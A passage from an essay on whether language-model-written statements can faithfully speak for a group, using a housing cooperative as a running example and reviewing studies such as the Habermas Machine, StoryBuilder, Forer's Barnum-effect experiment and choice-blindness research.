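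The example also suggests a limit. Wood and the others found their term by comparing experiences, so meeting one another helped them most. Some of Fricker's critics, including the philosophers José Medina and Gaile Pohlhaus, add that marginalised groups often have good concepts of their own, which more powerful people don't bother to learn. A model could make this worse by replacing a group's word with a more common one. If the older members say "minding the stairs" for the habit of looking in on anyone they haven't seen for a day, changing it to "mutual support" loses that specific meaning.

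### Many parents in one voice

In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried using a model to voice a community's experience. An American school district with about 50,000 pupils was reconsidering which neighbourhoods feed which schools, after more than 30 years without substantial changes. The researchers, some of whom worked for the district, took 2,480 accounts of personal experience from a survey and public meetings. Their system, StoryBuilder, sorted the accounts by theme. A language model then combined accounts with the same theme, typically three to five, into a short first-person story with a single invented narrator. Each story linked to the original comments. The model wrote 190 stories. Reviewers dropped 66, edited 44 and left 80 unchanged, and the district published the remaining 124.

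When annotators assessed 20 of the stories, they rated the narrator believable 97% of the time but the citations correct only 55% of the time. A story could therefore sound like a local parent while misattributing what parents had said. Few readers were likely to notice, since people opened a citation in only 12% of active visits to the site.

Of 21 community members interviewed, 17 found the stories and citations authentic and eight had concerns, so some evidently felt both ways. One said a story could have come from a different school district. Another was uneasy that the researchers had "created an avatar parent".

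In another experiment, 198 parents from across the United States each read four stories about rezoning. On a five-point scale, stories built mainly on experiences scored 3.72 for respect and 3.64 for trust, compared with 3.29 and 3.26 for stories built mainly on opinions. The type of story made no significant difference to how much parents changed their positions. The experiment compared AI-written stories only with each other, so it doesn't show that a composite works better than parents' own words. Some readers felt cheated when they learned that a model had written the stories.

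Respect and trust are valuable in a bitter local dispute, but they are more a sign that a story is appealing than that it is insightful. Finding out whether a story says what people had been struggling to say would require asking the people whose comments went into it, which Overney and colleagues leave to future work. A group that uses composite stories could send each one to its contributors with their original comments and ask what the model had added or lost.

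### From preference to authority

The cooperative's chair might defend the chatbot's statement with an argument that sounds reasonable at each step:

1. Members prefer the model's statement to their own.
2. Members are the best judges of their values.
3. So the model's statement expresses those values better.
4. So it may speak for them.

Experiments with the Habermas Machine found that people often prefer a model's group statement to one that a person wrote. But a preference depends on the alternative, and the cooperative's members could compare the model's finished paragraph only with their own separate replies. A text that three of them had worked on for two evenings would have been a fairer comparison. The chair can answer that most groups never set aside that much time. That is a good reason to use a model, but it doesn't show that the members couldn't have done as well.

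The finding that people overlook half of what matters to them is less at odds than it seems with the claim that members are the best judges of their values. Bond and colleagues counted an overlooked objective as a student's own only if the student later ticked it, so they too relied on people to recognise their values. The larger problem is that each member can recognise only their own values. None of the 90 members can learn by introspection what the other 89 think, or who got the last ten flats. The secretary, who has a survey and the lettings records, is a better judge of both. Members' judgement may also shift as they read, since a model's wording can change what people say they value.

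Even if members are good judges and prefer the statement, it may not express their values better, since they may prefer it for its appealing wording. The chair could instead ask which text is more accurate, which would help if members can judge accuracy separately from how much they like a text. Taylor's account suggests another reply: if the statement leads members to care about what it names, it will come to express their values even if it didn't at first. That may happen, but the statement would then have changed the group, and members should know they are voting on a change.

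The final step, from describing a group well to having the authority to speak for it, doesn't follow. A sociologist who lived in the building for a year might describe the residents' values better than any of them could, but would still have no right to sign a letter on their behalf.

The philosopher Linda Alcoff examines this gap in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991). She discusses Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. In 1988 a group of Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books were making it harder for them to be heard. Their complaint would apply even if the books were entirely accurate. Alcoff still thinks people should sometimes speak for others, since some people would otherwise have no advocate. She asks anyone who wants to do so to examine their motives, how their position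 affects what their words mean, what effects their words will have, and whether they will be accountable for them. Nobody can hold a chatbot accountable for what it writes, so the secretary or the board has to take responsibility.

Michael Saward, a political theorist, is more permissive. In *The Representative Claim* (2010), he treats representation as a claim that someone, elected or not, makes to an audience. The singer Bono, for example, said that he represented many Africans who had no voice, and admitted that they hadn't asked him to. On Saward's view, such a claim becomes legitimate if the people it concerns accept it and are free to reject it. The cooperative's board is offering applicants a description of the members, and the members may accept it even though a chatbot wrote it. So far, nobody has asked them whether the statement may represent them, or told them how to object. If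 they authorise it, its authority will come from that decision, and they could give a worse statement the same authority.

On a stricter view, a statement is fully a group's own only if the group writes it together. Research on constructed preferences gives this view some support. If people form many of their values while being asked about them, whoever asks helps decide what those values will be. Slovic reports a related worry that doctors may help form a patient's preferences while asking for consent. The philosopher Douglas MacLean argues that doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient. Members who draft a statement together also learn what the others mean by "open" or "fair", and what each will give up. On Gilbert's account of joint commitment, members need to openly express to one another their readiness to commit, which they don't do by replying privately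 to a secretary.

Groups often adopt texts they didn't write. Congregations recite creeds that are many centuries old, and Thomas Jefferson drafted most of the American Declaration of Independence. But Congress spent days revising Jefferson's draft and cut about a quarter of it, so the delegates made the text theirs by changing it as well as by voting for it.

The cooperative could treat the chatbot's paragraph the same way. If the secretary brought it to the annual meeting as a motion open to amendment, someone would probably ask whether "open to new people" means strangers have the same chance of a flat as cousins. The members would then have to settle the question the paragraph let them avoid.

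## What members' approval of a statement shows

Before the cooperative's members vote on the chatbot's paragraph, they may want to know how much the 81 favourable replies prove. The best evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, which DeepMind researchers trained to write statements that small groups would approve of. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 UK residents. The researchers asked which statements people preferred and also measured clarity, fairness and changes of mind, which helps to separate approval from other things a statement might achieve.

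The machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), who put communication at the centre of social life, as Fuchs explains in *Reason and Communication*. Tessler and colleagues credit Habermas with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The machine works like a mediator who meets each side in private. A group usually has five members, who never talk to one another. They spend about 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

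1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from the opinions.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The system treats these predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election, in which every member's ballot counts equally.
5. The system repeats this to produce several winners. Members rate and rank them, and their real votes select one.
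6. Each member privately criticises the selected statement. The system then drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and members vote again.
7. Members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The elections use the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time and has a rule for cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With this method, near-identical drafts don't split the vote.

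The researchers trained both models on the reactions of 2,473 earlier participants, using statements those people had rated highly for the drafting model and their rankings for the predicting model. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated election did the most to raise approval.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the model infers members' support for each draft instead of asking them. In the experiments, members could still reject a finalist that the model had wrongly predicted they would like. A town that relied only on the simulated election would lose that check.

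### Preferred, but not a fairer summary

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one person in each group the mediator. Mediators received instructions on writing group statements and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. They also agreed with the machine's statements more strongly and rated their quality higher.

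The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings. But people still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for length.

Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, judged the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less illogical than an amateur's. They also thought the machine's statements captured the majority's perspective better and were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. But they saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly. Of all these measures, fair summary comes closest to fidelity to members' attitudes.

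The members were in a poor position to judge fairness. They had written their opinions in private, and the researchers measured endorsement by asking, "do you personally agree with this statement?" A member can answer that without knowing what the other four think.

The mediators were also fairly easy to beat. They were ordinary participants, and this comparison had no round of criticism, so they could not revise a draft after hearing objections. The machine could not revise either, but it had already learned from thousands of people's reactions. A professional mediator, or someone who had known the group for years, might have done better. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on the machine's speed, its equal treatment of members' votes and its potential to serve large groups than on its beating people. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes.

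Criticism improved the machine's statements. In three separate samples, members preferred the revised version in 64% to 68% of their final choices. They might have preferred it only because they had put effort into criticizing the first version, so another experiment tested this with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but the machine wrote some of the new statements without using them. Members ranked the statements higher when the machine had used the criticisms. This is a good reason for the cooperative to collect objections before it votes.

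The experiments also involved strangers discussing national policy. These groups had no budget, rules or shared history, so the only thing a statement could get right or wrong was what their members thought. The cooperative's members, however, could approve just as warmly of a paragraph that was wrong about who had been getting the flats.

### Whether members' views changed

After each round, members said which text best expressed their current view. They chose the final group statement on 66.6% of rounds and their own original opinion on 33.3%. They reported no change in their view on 60.3% of rounds. So on at least 26.9% of rounds, a member reported the same view as before but thought the group's text expressed it better than their own words had.

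Members' approval of the model's statement is the experiment's best evidence that a model can put into words what people already think. But this evidence is less impressive than it sounds, because members had only five minutes to write their own opinions, while the model could draw on everyone's arguments.

In another 30.1% of rounds, members said they had moved closer to the group's opinion. The researchers also measured agreement directly, as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question. A group that splits four to one scores 60 points (80% minus 20%). The average score rose by about eight points over the session, and in one sample the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

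Reading other people's opinions did not by itself bring views together. When a further 372 people rated one another's opinions without seeing any group statement, their agreement did not change. Views did converge when a human mediator wrote the group's preferred statement, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than anything special about AI.

If a statement changes people's views, their approval afterwards doesn't show that it matched what they thought beforehand. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who were demographically representative of the UK, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, so "most of us want to make entry easier" would have been false at the start and true at the end.

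The later view may still be the better one to report. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements from the machine had caused such shifts, and people may have thought harder. But the assembly did not include the usual expert testimony, and the machine does not check facts. What members approve after three one-hour sessions of this kind is a weak approximation of what they would accept after informed reflection.

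### How much weight the minority received

The researchers tested whether the machine favoured majorities by converting each text into 768 numbers representing its meaning. They used these numbers to place each text on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would produce the group statement's position.

Suppose the majority's opinions are at +1 and the minority's at −1. A statement that gives the minority a weight of 0.29 is at 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42, and one that gives it a weight of 0.36 is at 0.28, closer to the middle. The first drafts gave minorities an average weight of 0.29, and the statements revised after criticism gave them 0.36. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, so the first drafts represented them in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave them somewhat more weight than that.

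This is reassuring about the overall stance, but the measure is rough. The positions of members' written opinions correlated at 0.64 with the members' own ratings of the issue, where 1 would be a perfect match. A statement can also have the right overall stance and still misreport what people said.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) give an example from the machine's predecessor in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Three people were asked whether Britain should lower its speed limits. The first wanted lower limits, to reduce pollution and deaths. The second was content with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The third thought the limits were mainly fine.

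The model wrote that the group believed "speed limits are currently appropriate" but wanted stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of speeding. Two of the three members had asked for at least some lower limits, and nobody had mentioned education. All three might accept the statement as a sensible compromise, but it is a poor report of what they wrote.

### Whether agreement is the right aim

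Some political theorists think the Habermas Machine is designed for the wrong goal. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that it is built to predict and satisfy people's preferences, whereas deliberation should help people work out what to prefer. The process also has to end with an agreed text, so a group can't conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández adds that this is a misreading of Habermas, who thought people in a discussion should be open to agreement but didn't think they had to reach it.

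In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) argue that participants change position because an algorithm has calculated what they will find acceptable, not because their peers have given them arguments. They call this "deliberation without citizens". Volpe (2025) also questions the nature of machine-generated agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's worry as a possible conflict between optimising for consensus and people's autonomy in discussion.

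Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They reply that a group statement can describe several opinions, and that people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process even if they don't fully share its view. Their 2026 paper defines common ground as what people accept for the purpose of a conversation, which need not be a deep personal belief. Common ground could take the form "we agree on X but disagree on Y". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* likewise notes that a user could prompt the machine to highlight disagreement.

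This is a good answer to the charge that the machine must hide conflict, but it also makes approval weaker evidence of what people value. If members can endorse a text because the process was fair, or because they can live with it for now, their approval doesn't show that they hold the values it names. That matters a great deal for a sentence that begins "we believe", though hardly at all for a compromise on parking.

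The claim that calculation rather than argument changes people's minds goes beyond the evidence. Group statements contain arguments, many of them from other members. Tessler and colleagues found that members did not move further towards the majority when more of the statements they read leaned that way. The experiments don't show which part of a statement persuaded people. A group doesn't need to argue to find out what its members currently think, so this criticism applies mainly to statements presented as the group's considered view.

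Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, raises two further problems in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). The study did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another more, so the machine may have found wording they could agree on without reducing the tension between them. People may also endorse a text more readily when they think a neutral machine wrote it. Researchers could test this by showing people identical statements and varying only the named writer.

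A later experiment supports the general worry that people can like a process that doesn't achieve its aim. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to allocate money to charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase consensus, but participants clearly preferred having one. Many who favoured a facilitator that summarised the discussion said its recaps gave the conversation structure. They may well have been right about that, but their preference would have been a misleading measure of consensus.

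### What counts as approval

Even a simple approval figure depends on how one counts. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) scored the same 100 human groups in several ways. According to the dataset's record of members' solutions, 24% reached full consensus. The figure was 52% when the researchers used the answers members submitted, and 57% when they counted only members who had posted a message. As the title indicates, simulated groups reached consensus too often, so the secretary can't replace the members' vote with a simulated one.

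The cooperative has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the nine members who did not endorse the statement never replied, the board could report approval as either 90% of members or 100% of replies. The second figure leaves out the nine, some of whom may have disagreed but stayed silent out of politeness.

Records of formal decisions can be even less informative. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) uses such records to derive bounds on how often a group passes a proposal that at least one party doesn't actively support. Suppose a group passed *M* decisions, and the records show someone standing aside in *D* of them and everyone actively supporting *E* of them. The share of decisions without full support then lies between *D*/*M* and 1 − *E*/*M*.

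Suppose the cooperative has passed 40 motions. The minutes show that someone stood aside on six and that everyone actively supported ten. The share of motions without full support could be anywhere from 15% to 75%. If the minutes record only that the motions passed, the share could be anywhere from zero to 100%. The secretary can avoid this uncertainty by letting members answer "I support this", "I can live with this" or "I object".

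People who approve of one text may also approve of the alternatives. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), people could accept more than one response to each prompt. A small analysis of 20 participants found that they accepted between 1.3 and 2.7 responses per prompt on average. Between 71% and 100% of the responses each person accepted had the support of at least two people in their three-person group. Participants who accepted more responses did not appear to be less discerning. Choosing a single winner can therefore hide other texts that most people would also have accepted, and the cooperative's members might have liked a quite different paragraph just as much.

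### Approval as evidence

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much members' approval should change one's confidence that a statement is faithful. The calculation compares how likely members would be to approve a faithful statement with how likely they would be to approve an unfaithful one.

Suppose the secretary has a paragraph that is either faithful to the cooperative or generic, meaning that it would suit almost any housing cooperative. The board will be satisfied if at least 80% of members approve. A faithful paragraph would achieve this nine times in ten, and a generic one three times in four. Before the vote, the board thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. In 200 such cases, the results would on average be:

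| Paragraph | At least 80% approve | Fewer approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Generic | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| **Total** | **165** | **35** | **200** |

Of the 165 paragraphs that pass, 90 are faithful, so the vote raises the board's confidence that a paragraph is faithful only from 50% to about 55%.

Multiplying the odds gives the same result. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2, so odds of 1 to 1 become 1.2 to 1, or about 55%.

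The board would learn more from a failed vote than from a successful one. Only 10 of the 35 paragraphs that fail are faithful, so the board's confidence that a paragraph is faithful would drop from 50% to about 29%. Asking members for approval is therefore useful mainly for catching unfaithful statements.

These probabilities are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If only one generic paragraph in ten could win 80% approval, the likelihood ratio would be 9 and the board could be 90% confident after a successful vote. But people readily accept vague descriptions as true of themselves (the Barnum effect), so a high pass rate for generic paragraphs is plausible. Surveying more members would measure approval more precisely, but it wouldn't help much if they would approve of a generic paragraph too.

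To get some idea of how a generic paragraph would do, the board could ask the chatbot to describe a housing cooperative without giving it any members' replies, then show that text to half the members and the real statement to the other half. If both get about 90% approval, the original 81 replies are very weak evidence that the statement fits this cooperative in particular.

Approval is more informative when a statement contains something members would rather not hear. Few people would endorse "relatives got eight of our last ten flats, and we want that to change" just because it sounds pleasant. If 81 members had agreed with that sentence, the board would have learned much more than it did from their agreement that a home is more than four walls.

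Bakker and colleagues tested whether approval depended on what members had written. When generating some of the statements, they left out one or two members' opinions without telling them. The members left out agreed with the resulting statements less than the others, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale. Ratings of the statements' quality hardly differed. The model was therefore doing more than writing text that people in general would like.

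A difference of less than half a point is small. The excluded people may have held opinions similar to those of the remaining members, or they may have approved for reasons unrelated to their own input. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not know exactly why the statements are preferred".

The cooperative could run a version of this test by having the secretary ask the chatbot for a second statement, written without the newer members' replies. Those members would then rate both without knowing which is which. If they approve of both equally, their approval doesn't show that the original statement took account of what they wrote.

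### When approval is also the target

The Habermas Machine was trained on people's approval, selects drafts by predicted approval, and did well in experiments that largely measured approval. This is the right way to build and test a system meant to write text that a group will endorse. But the more a system optimises for approval, the less approval shows about anything else. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target.

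In the cooperative's case, testing more than one draft can quickly weaken the evidence. Suppose the secretary prepares two drafts, either both faithful or both generic, tests both on the members, and tells the board only about one that wins 80% approval. If the drafts succeed or fail independently, at least one will pass 99% of the time when both are faithful and about 94% of the time when both are generic. A reported success then raises the board's confidence that the drafts are faithful from 50% to only about 51%. With four drafts, it would remain almost exactly 50%.

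Real drafts resemble one another, so their results wouldn't be independent, and the evidence would weaken more slowly as more drafts are compared. The Habermas Machine also selects among its 16 candidates using predicted votes, which are sometimes wrong. But the number of drafts and the way the winner was chosen still matter when interpreting members' approval of it.

Selecting statements for approval can also reduce their fidelity. Suppose 60 members would endorse a draft that mentions the eight flats that went to relatives, and 81 would endorse "we stay open to new people". A system that maximises approval will choose the vaguer sentence, and more accurate predictions would make it do so more reliably.

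Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements, although the machine's statements for small groups were informative. They also note that people would struggle to tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included some that nobody had expressed. They suggest showing members the machine's predictions about them, so that members can correct any mistakes. They also suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and combining the statements in stages. Members could then check their own table's statement before it was merged into a larger one.

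Some newer systems require even less of members. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI agents deliberate on people's behalf because many people don't have time to do the reading and writing. If an agent also approved a final statement for its user, that approval would only be a prediction of the user's opinion, and the user might read the statement and disagree.

The cooperative can reduce the problem by checking accuracy before it asks for approval. Two members who had no part in the drafting could compare each draft with the replies, the rules and the lettings records, and remove any sentence that these don't support. The other members would then vote on the edited drafts. They might still choose the blandest one, but they would not choose a false one because it was more pleasant to read.

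## Why people accept general descriptions as their own

Decades of experiments on individuals make it plausible that the cooperative's members would approve of a generic paragraph. People often accept a description as true of themselves for reasons other than its accuracy. They may accept it because it flatters them, is too general to be wrong, or was presented to them as being about them. This tendency is called the acceptance effect.

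### Forer's experiment

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a trick played on 39 students in an introductory psychology class. The students took a personality test, and a week later each received a typed sketch with their own name on it. The sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of their 13 statements from an astrology book sold at newsstands. One read "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", and another described the reader as sociable at some times and reserved at others.

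Before learning of the trick, the students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). The average rating was about 4.3, and only five students gave less than 4. They also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and accepted an average of 10.2 of the 13. All but one agreed that they were self-critical, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

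The students gave the test an average of 4.3 too, and these ratings were not significantly related to how many statements a student had accepted. The least impressed student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that once enough of a sketch fits, people accept all of it and then trust whatever produced it. A member of the cooperative who likes most of the secretary's paragraph might similarly endorse all of it and decide that the chatbot understands the cooperative. Forer thought overall verdicts were more misleading than verdicts on single statements, so the secretary would do better to ask about each sentence separately.

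Meehl (1956) gave the phenomenon its usual name, the Barnum effect, in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*. His colleague Donald Paterson had compared some psychologists' reports to the work of the showman P. T. Barnum. Meehl complained that these reports contained statements like "this patient has some trouble relating emotionally to others", which are true of most psychiatric patients, so a doctor learns nothing from them about the particular patient.

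Meehl also warned that readers can miss a doubtful claim when it is placed among safe ones. The cooperative's paragraph is written this way. Hardly anyone would dispute that a home is more than four walls or that members look after one another, so readers have already agreed several times when they reach "we stay open to new people", which the lettings records give reason to doubt.

### What makes people more willing to accept a description

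Many psychologists repeated Forer's experiment with variations. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, review the results.

One of the best-supported explanations is that people prefer favourable descriptions. In an early study by Sundberg, the most widely accepted descriptions had five times as many favourable statements as unfavourable ones, while the least accepted had twice as many. Later experiments varied the favourability and found the same preference. Vanity may not be the only reason, because making a description more favourable can also change how many people it is true of. For example, "generally cheerful" is probably true of most people.

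People also rate a description as more accurate if they believe it is about them in particular. Snyder and Larson told some participants that a general description had been written specifically for them, and told others that it was generally true of people. The first group found it more accurate. Several later studies replicated this, although two found only a trend in the same direction. The same paragraph could therefore win more approval if the secretary's covering note to the cooperative reads "This is what your replies say about us" than if it reads "This is a draft about housing cooperatives".

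A trusted source often makes little difference to whether people accept a description. In one comparison, people rated descriptions from inexperienced students almost as highly as those from a professional psychologist. However, people accept unfavorable descriptions more readily from someone of high status. Two studies, from 1972 and 1984, found no significant difference between computer printouts and handwritten profiles, but those printouts are weak evidence about a chatbot that can discuss its answer.

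Dickson and Kelly dispute that this shows people are gullible. People accept many Barnum statements because the statements are true and because they have nothing to compare them with. When Greene asked students directly whether a general description captured them as unique individuals, they said that it didn't and that it would suit their classmates just as well. In a later study by Harris and Greene, students rated Barnum descriptions as more accurate but less individual than descriptions based on their real test results.

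The secretary asked members only whether they recognised the cooperative in the statement. It would have helped to ask also whether the statement was just as true of other housing cooperatives. Members who have never lived in another one may not know, but if most members said yes, the 81 favourable replies would be weak evidence that the statement describes this cooperative in particular.

Accepting a description can also change how people see themselves. Dickson and Kelly describe an experiment in which people read an astrological profile that described them as either high or low in dominance and desire for change. Those with the "high" profile then gave themselves higher scores on a personality questionnaire. The researchers did not measure whether they also behaved differently.

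### Invented predictions attributed to AI

*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), an MIT thesis, tested whether people also accept invented descriptions from AI. The analysis covered 238 adults recruited online. They gave their date, time and place of birth, took a short personality test, and played ten rounds of an investment game with $10,000 of virtual money. Each then received three predictions about their future investing, one supposedly from astrology, one from their personality test, and one from an AI model that had analysed their play.

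Lee had in fact written the predictions in advance. Half the participants read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would earn below-average returns. Within each half, the predictions attributed to the three sources were almost identical, apart from an opening mention of the Moon, Myers-Briggs types or digital footprints.

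Participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7. In Lee's statistical model, the favourable AI prediction had a perceived validity of 5.1 for a typical woman with a bachelor's degree, the model's reference case. The astrological version scored 0.66 points lower, and the version based on personality didn't differ significantly from the AI one. Participants also rated the AI prediction as slightly more personalised than valid, although it didn't depend on anything they had done.

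Attitudes to AI had a modest effect on ratings. People who scored ten points higher on a 4-to-40 scale of these attitudes rated the AI prediction about 0.4 points more valid, and the effect on perceived reliability was nearly twice as large. People more interested in their own investing also gave higher ratings. Familiarity with AI and a more analytical style of thinking had no significant effect on perceived validity, so a board can't assume that its more analytical members are more likely to notice an empty statement.

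People who believed the astrological and personality predictions also tended to believe the AI one. Lee takes this as a sign of "rational superstition", meaning trust in AI based more on intuition than on critical evaluation. But each participant rated much the same claim three times, so someone who already thought of themselves as a rational investor had a good reason to agree with all three, whatever they thought of astrology.

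A companion study in the thesis found that people saw favourable predictions as significantly more valid, personalised, reliable and useful than unfavourable ones. In the main analysis, perceived validity was 1.19 points lower for unfavourable predictions, at about the middle of the scale, and the drop was similar for all three sources. It was larger than the gap between AI and astrology, so whether a prediction was favourable mattered more than its supposed source. As in the older experiments, some of the difference may reflect honest judgements of accuracy, since more people probably consider themselves level-headed than impulsive.

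Lee did not give anyone a real prediction based on their play. The results show that people will accept an invented description from AI, but not whether they would have preferred an accurate one.

### How high a generic answer can score

*AI and My Values*, a study in which 20 people texted a chatbot for a month, compared informed answers with uninformed ones. Yun and colleagues had a model answer five questions as if it were the participant. Two questions were the same for everyone, one about wealth and one about whether community or individual freedom matters more. Participants had written the other three themselves, as questions they would ask a potential friend.

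The model wrote four answers to each question. It based one on the person's chats, one on their scores in a questionnaire about 19 values, and one on random value scores with no information about the person. It wrote the fourth to express the opposite of the person's views. Participants rated the unlabelled answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The researchers converted the averages to percentages, with 1 as 0% and 6 as 100%.

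| Basis of the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month of chats | 76% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| Questionnaire scores | 77% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| Random values | 51% | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Opposite views | 37% | 42% | 25% | 35% |

The 51% corresponds to an average rating of about 3.5, the middle of the scale. It doesn't mean that people accepted half of the random answers or that they were guessing. It shows how well an answer can do when the model knows nothing about the person. The 77% therefore doesn't measure, on its own, how much the model learned from a month of conversation. The chats added 26 points over the random answers, but only four over the answers based on the questionnaire.

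Even 51% may be too low a baseline for a group statement. The random answers named particular values, often the wrong ones for the reader. Some participants gave the answers middling scores because they were "nice" or general enough to cover any values. A text written to be as agreeable as possible might have scored considerably higher, and the cooperative's chair had asked for something short and warm.

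The ratings also don't separate content from style, so a participant could give a high score to an answer that used their turns of phrase but didn't quite match their opinion. The percentages are rough, since there were only 20 participants, most in their early twenties.

Participants also compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their questionnaire answers and the other on the model's predictions of those answers. Fifteen chose the chart based on their answers and five chose the model's. The five didn't necessarily choose it because it flattered them. One had misread some of the questions, and another said she tended to pick answers in the middle.

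The evidence of undue influence was clearer when participants read the model's reasons. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model predicted a 2 because he had never mentioned the subject in his chats. He read this explanation and agreed: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants found the model's reasoning so persuasive that they immediately changed how they saw themselves.

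### Defending an answer one didn't give

People can even argue for the opposite of what they said a few minutes earlier. Psychologists call this choice blindness. People don't notice that their choice has been switched, and they often then give reasons for the choice they didn't make.

Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg demonstrated this effect with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They gave 160 people in Sweden a paper survey and asked how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as one on whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The survey was on a clipboard with a patch of glue on the back. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper with two of the original statements peeled away and exposed reversed versions. Someone who had agreed that monitoring should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed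 that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them.

Most participants (69%) missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. In a study during Sweden's 2010 election campaign, Hall and colleagues altered people's answers to a survey of political issues to make the answers appear to favour the other side. Participants noticed at most 22% of the changes, and 92% accepted the altered overall result as their own.

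Later work partly supports these findings. Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that false feedback about people's political attitudes could shift those attitudes, with the shift still measurable a week later. Rieznik and colleagues (2017) also found choice blindness about political statements in Argentina, but unlike in Sweden, people's voting intentions didn't change. Opinions people held with confidence were also much harder to reverse.

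Some participants may have trusted the paper in front of them, as people normally can, or felt too embarrassed to say that something was wrong. Even so, the experiments show that a fluent defence of a statement is poor evidence that the speaker already held that view. When the secretary presents a paragraph as a summary of members' replies, members may assume they said something like it and give reasons for it. The secretary can guard against this by returning each member's original reply with the draft.

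### From one person to a whole group

All these experiments, including the studies in Dickson and Kelly's review, used descriptions of individuals. Most participants in the reviewed studies were university students. No well-known study has repeated Forer's experiment with groups by giving several congregations or associations the same statement and asking each whether it was theirs.

A similar effect probably occurs in groups. Each member reads a group statement individually and can give its vague words a different meaning. A group also provides more examples that seem to fit the statement. A member can accept "We look after one another" after recalling one neighbour who once brought soup, and among 90 households there will be several such neighbours. Members also seldom have another group to compare theirs with, because few people have lived in several housing cooperatives, though most have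 been close to many other individuals.

Joanne Martin and colleagues described a similar pattern in companies in *The Uniqueness Paradox in Organizational Stories* (1983). Organisations express what makes them special through stories that many other organisations also tell, with small changes. Examples include the boss who shows a human side and the junior employee who rises to the top. The story people tell may well be true of their company, even though they are wrong to think it sets the company apart.

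But a group also has defences against accepting a general description that an individual lacks. Some of its conduct is on record, unlike a person's insecurities, so the description can be checked against it. Its members also disagree, so a sentence that pleases a housing cooperative's board may annoy someone whose cousin didn't get a flat. People may also be less protective of their cooperative than of their own character.

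Forer's experiment would have failed if any student had seen a neighbour's sketch, so he handed the sketches out on the day of a quiz, when students had to sit two seats apart. Members of a cooperative can compare notes, but they will usually have read the same statement. To discover that it is generic, they would need to see what the chatbot wrote for someone else.

The Barnum effect probably occurs in groups, but nobody knows how strong it is there. Forer's figures come from a classroom, so they shouldn't be applied directly to a congregation or a town. A group can instead measure the effect on its own statement with two fairly simple tests.

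### Showing members the opposite

The easier test is an opposite-statement control. The secretary writes an equally attractive opposite of a sentence from the draft. The opposite of "we stay open to new people and new ideas" might be "we protect the community we have, and we change it with care". Half the members, chosen at random, rate the original, and the other half rate the opposite.

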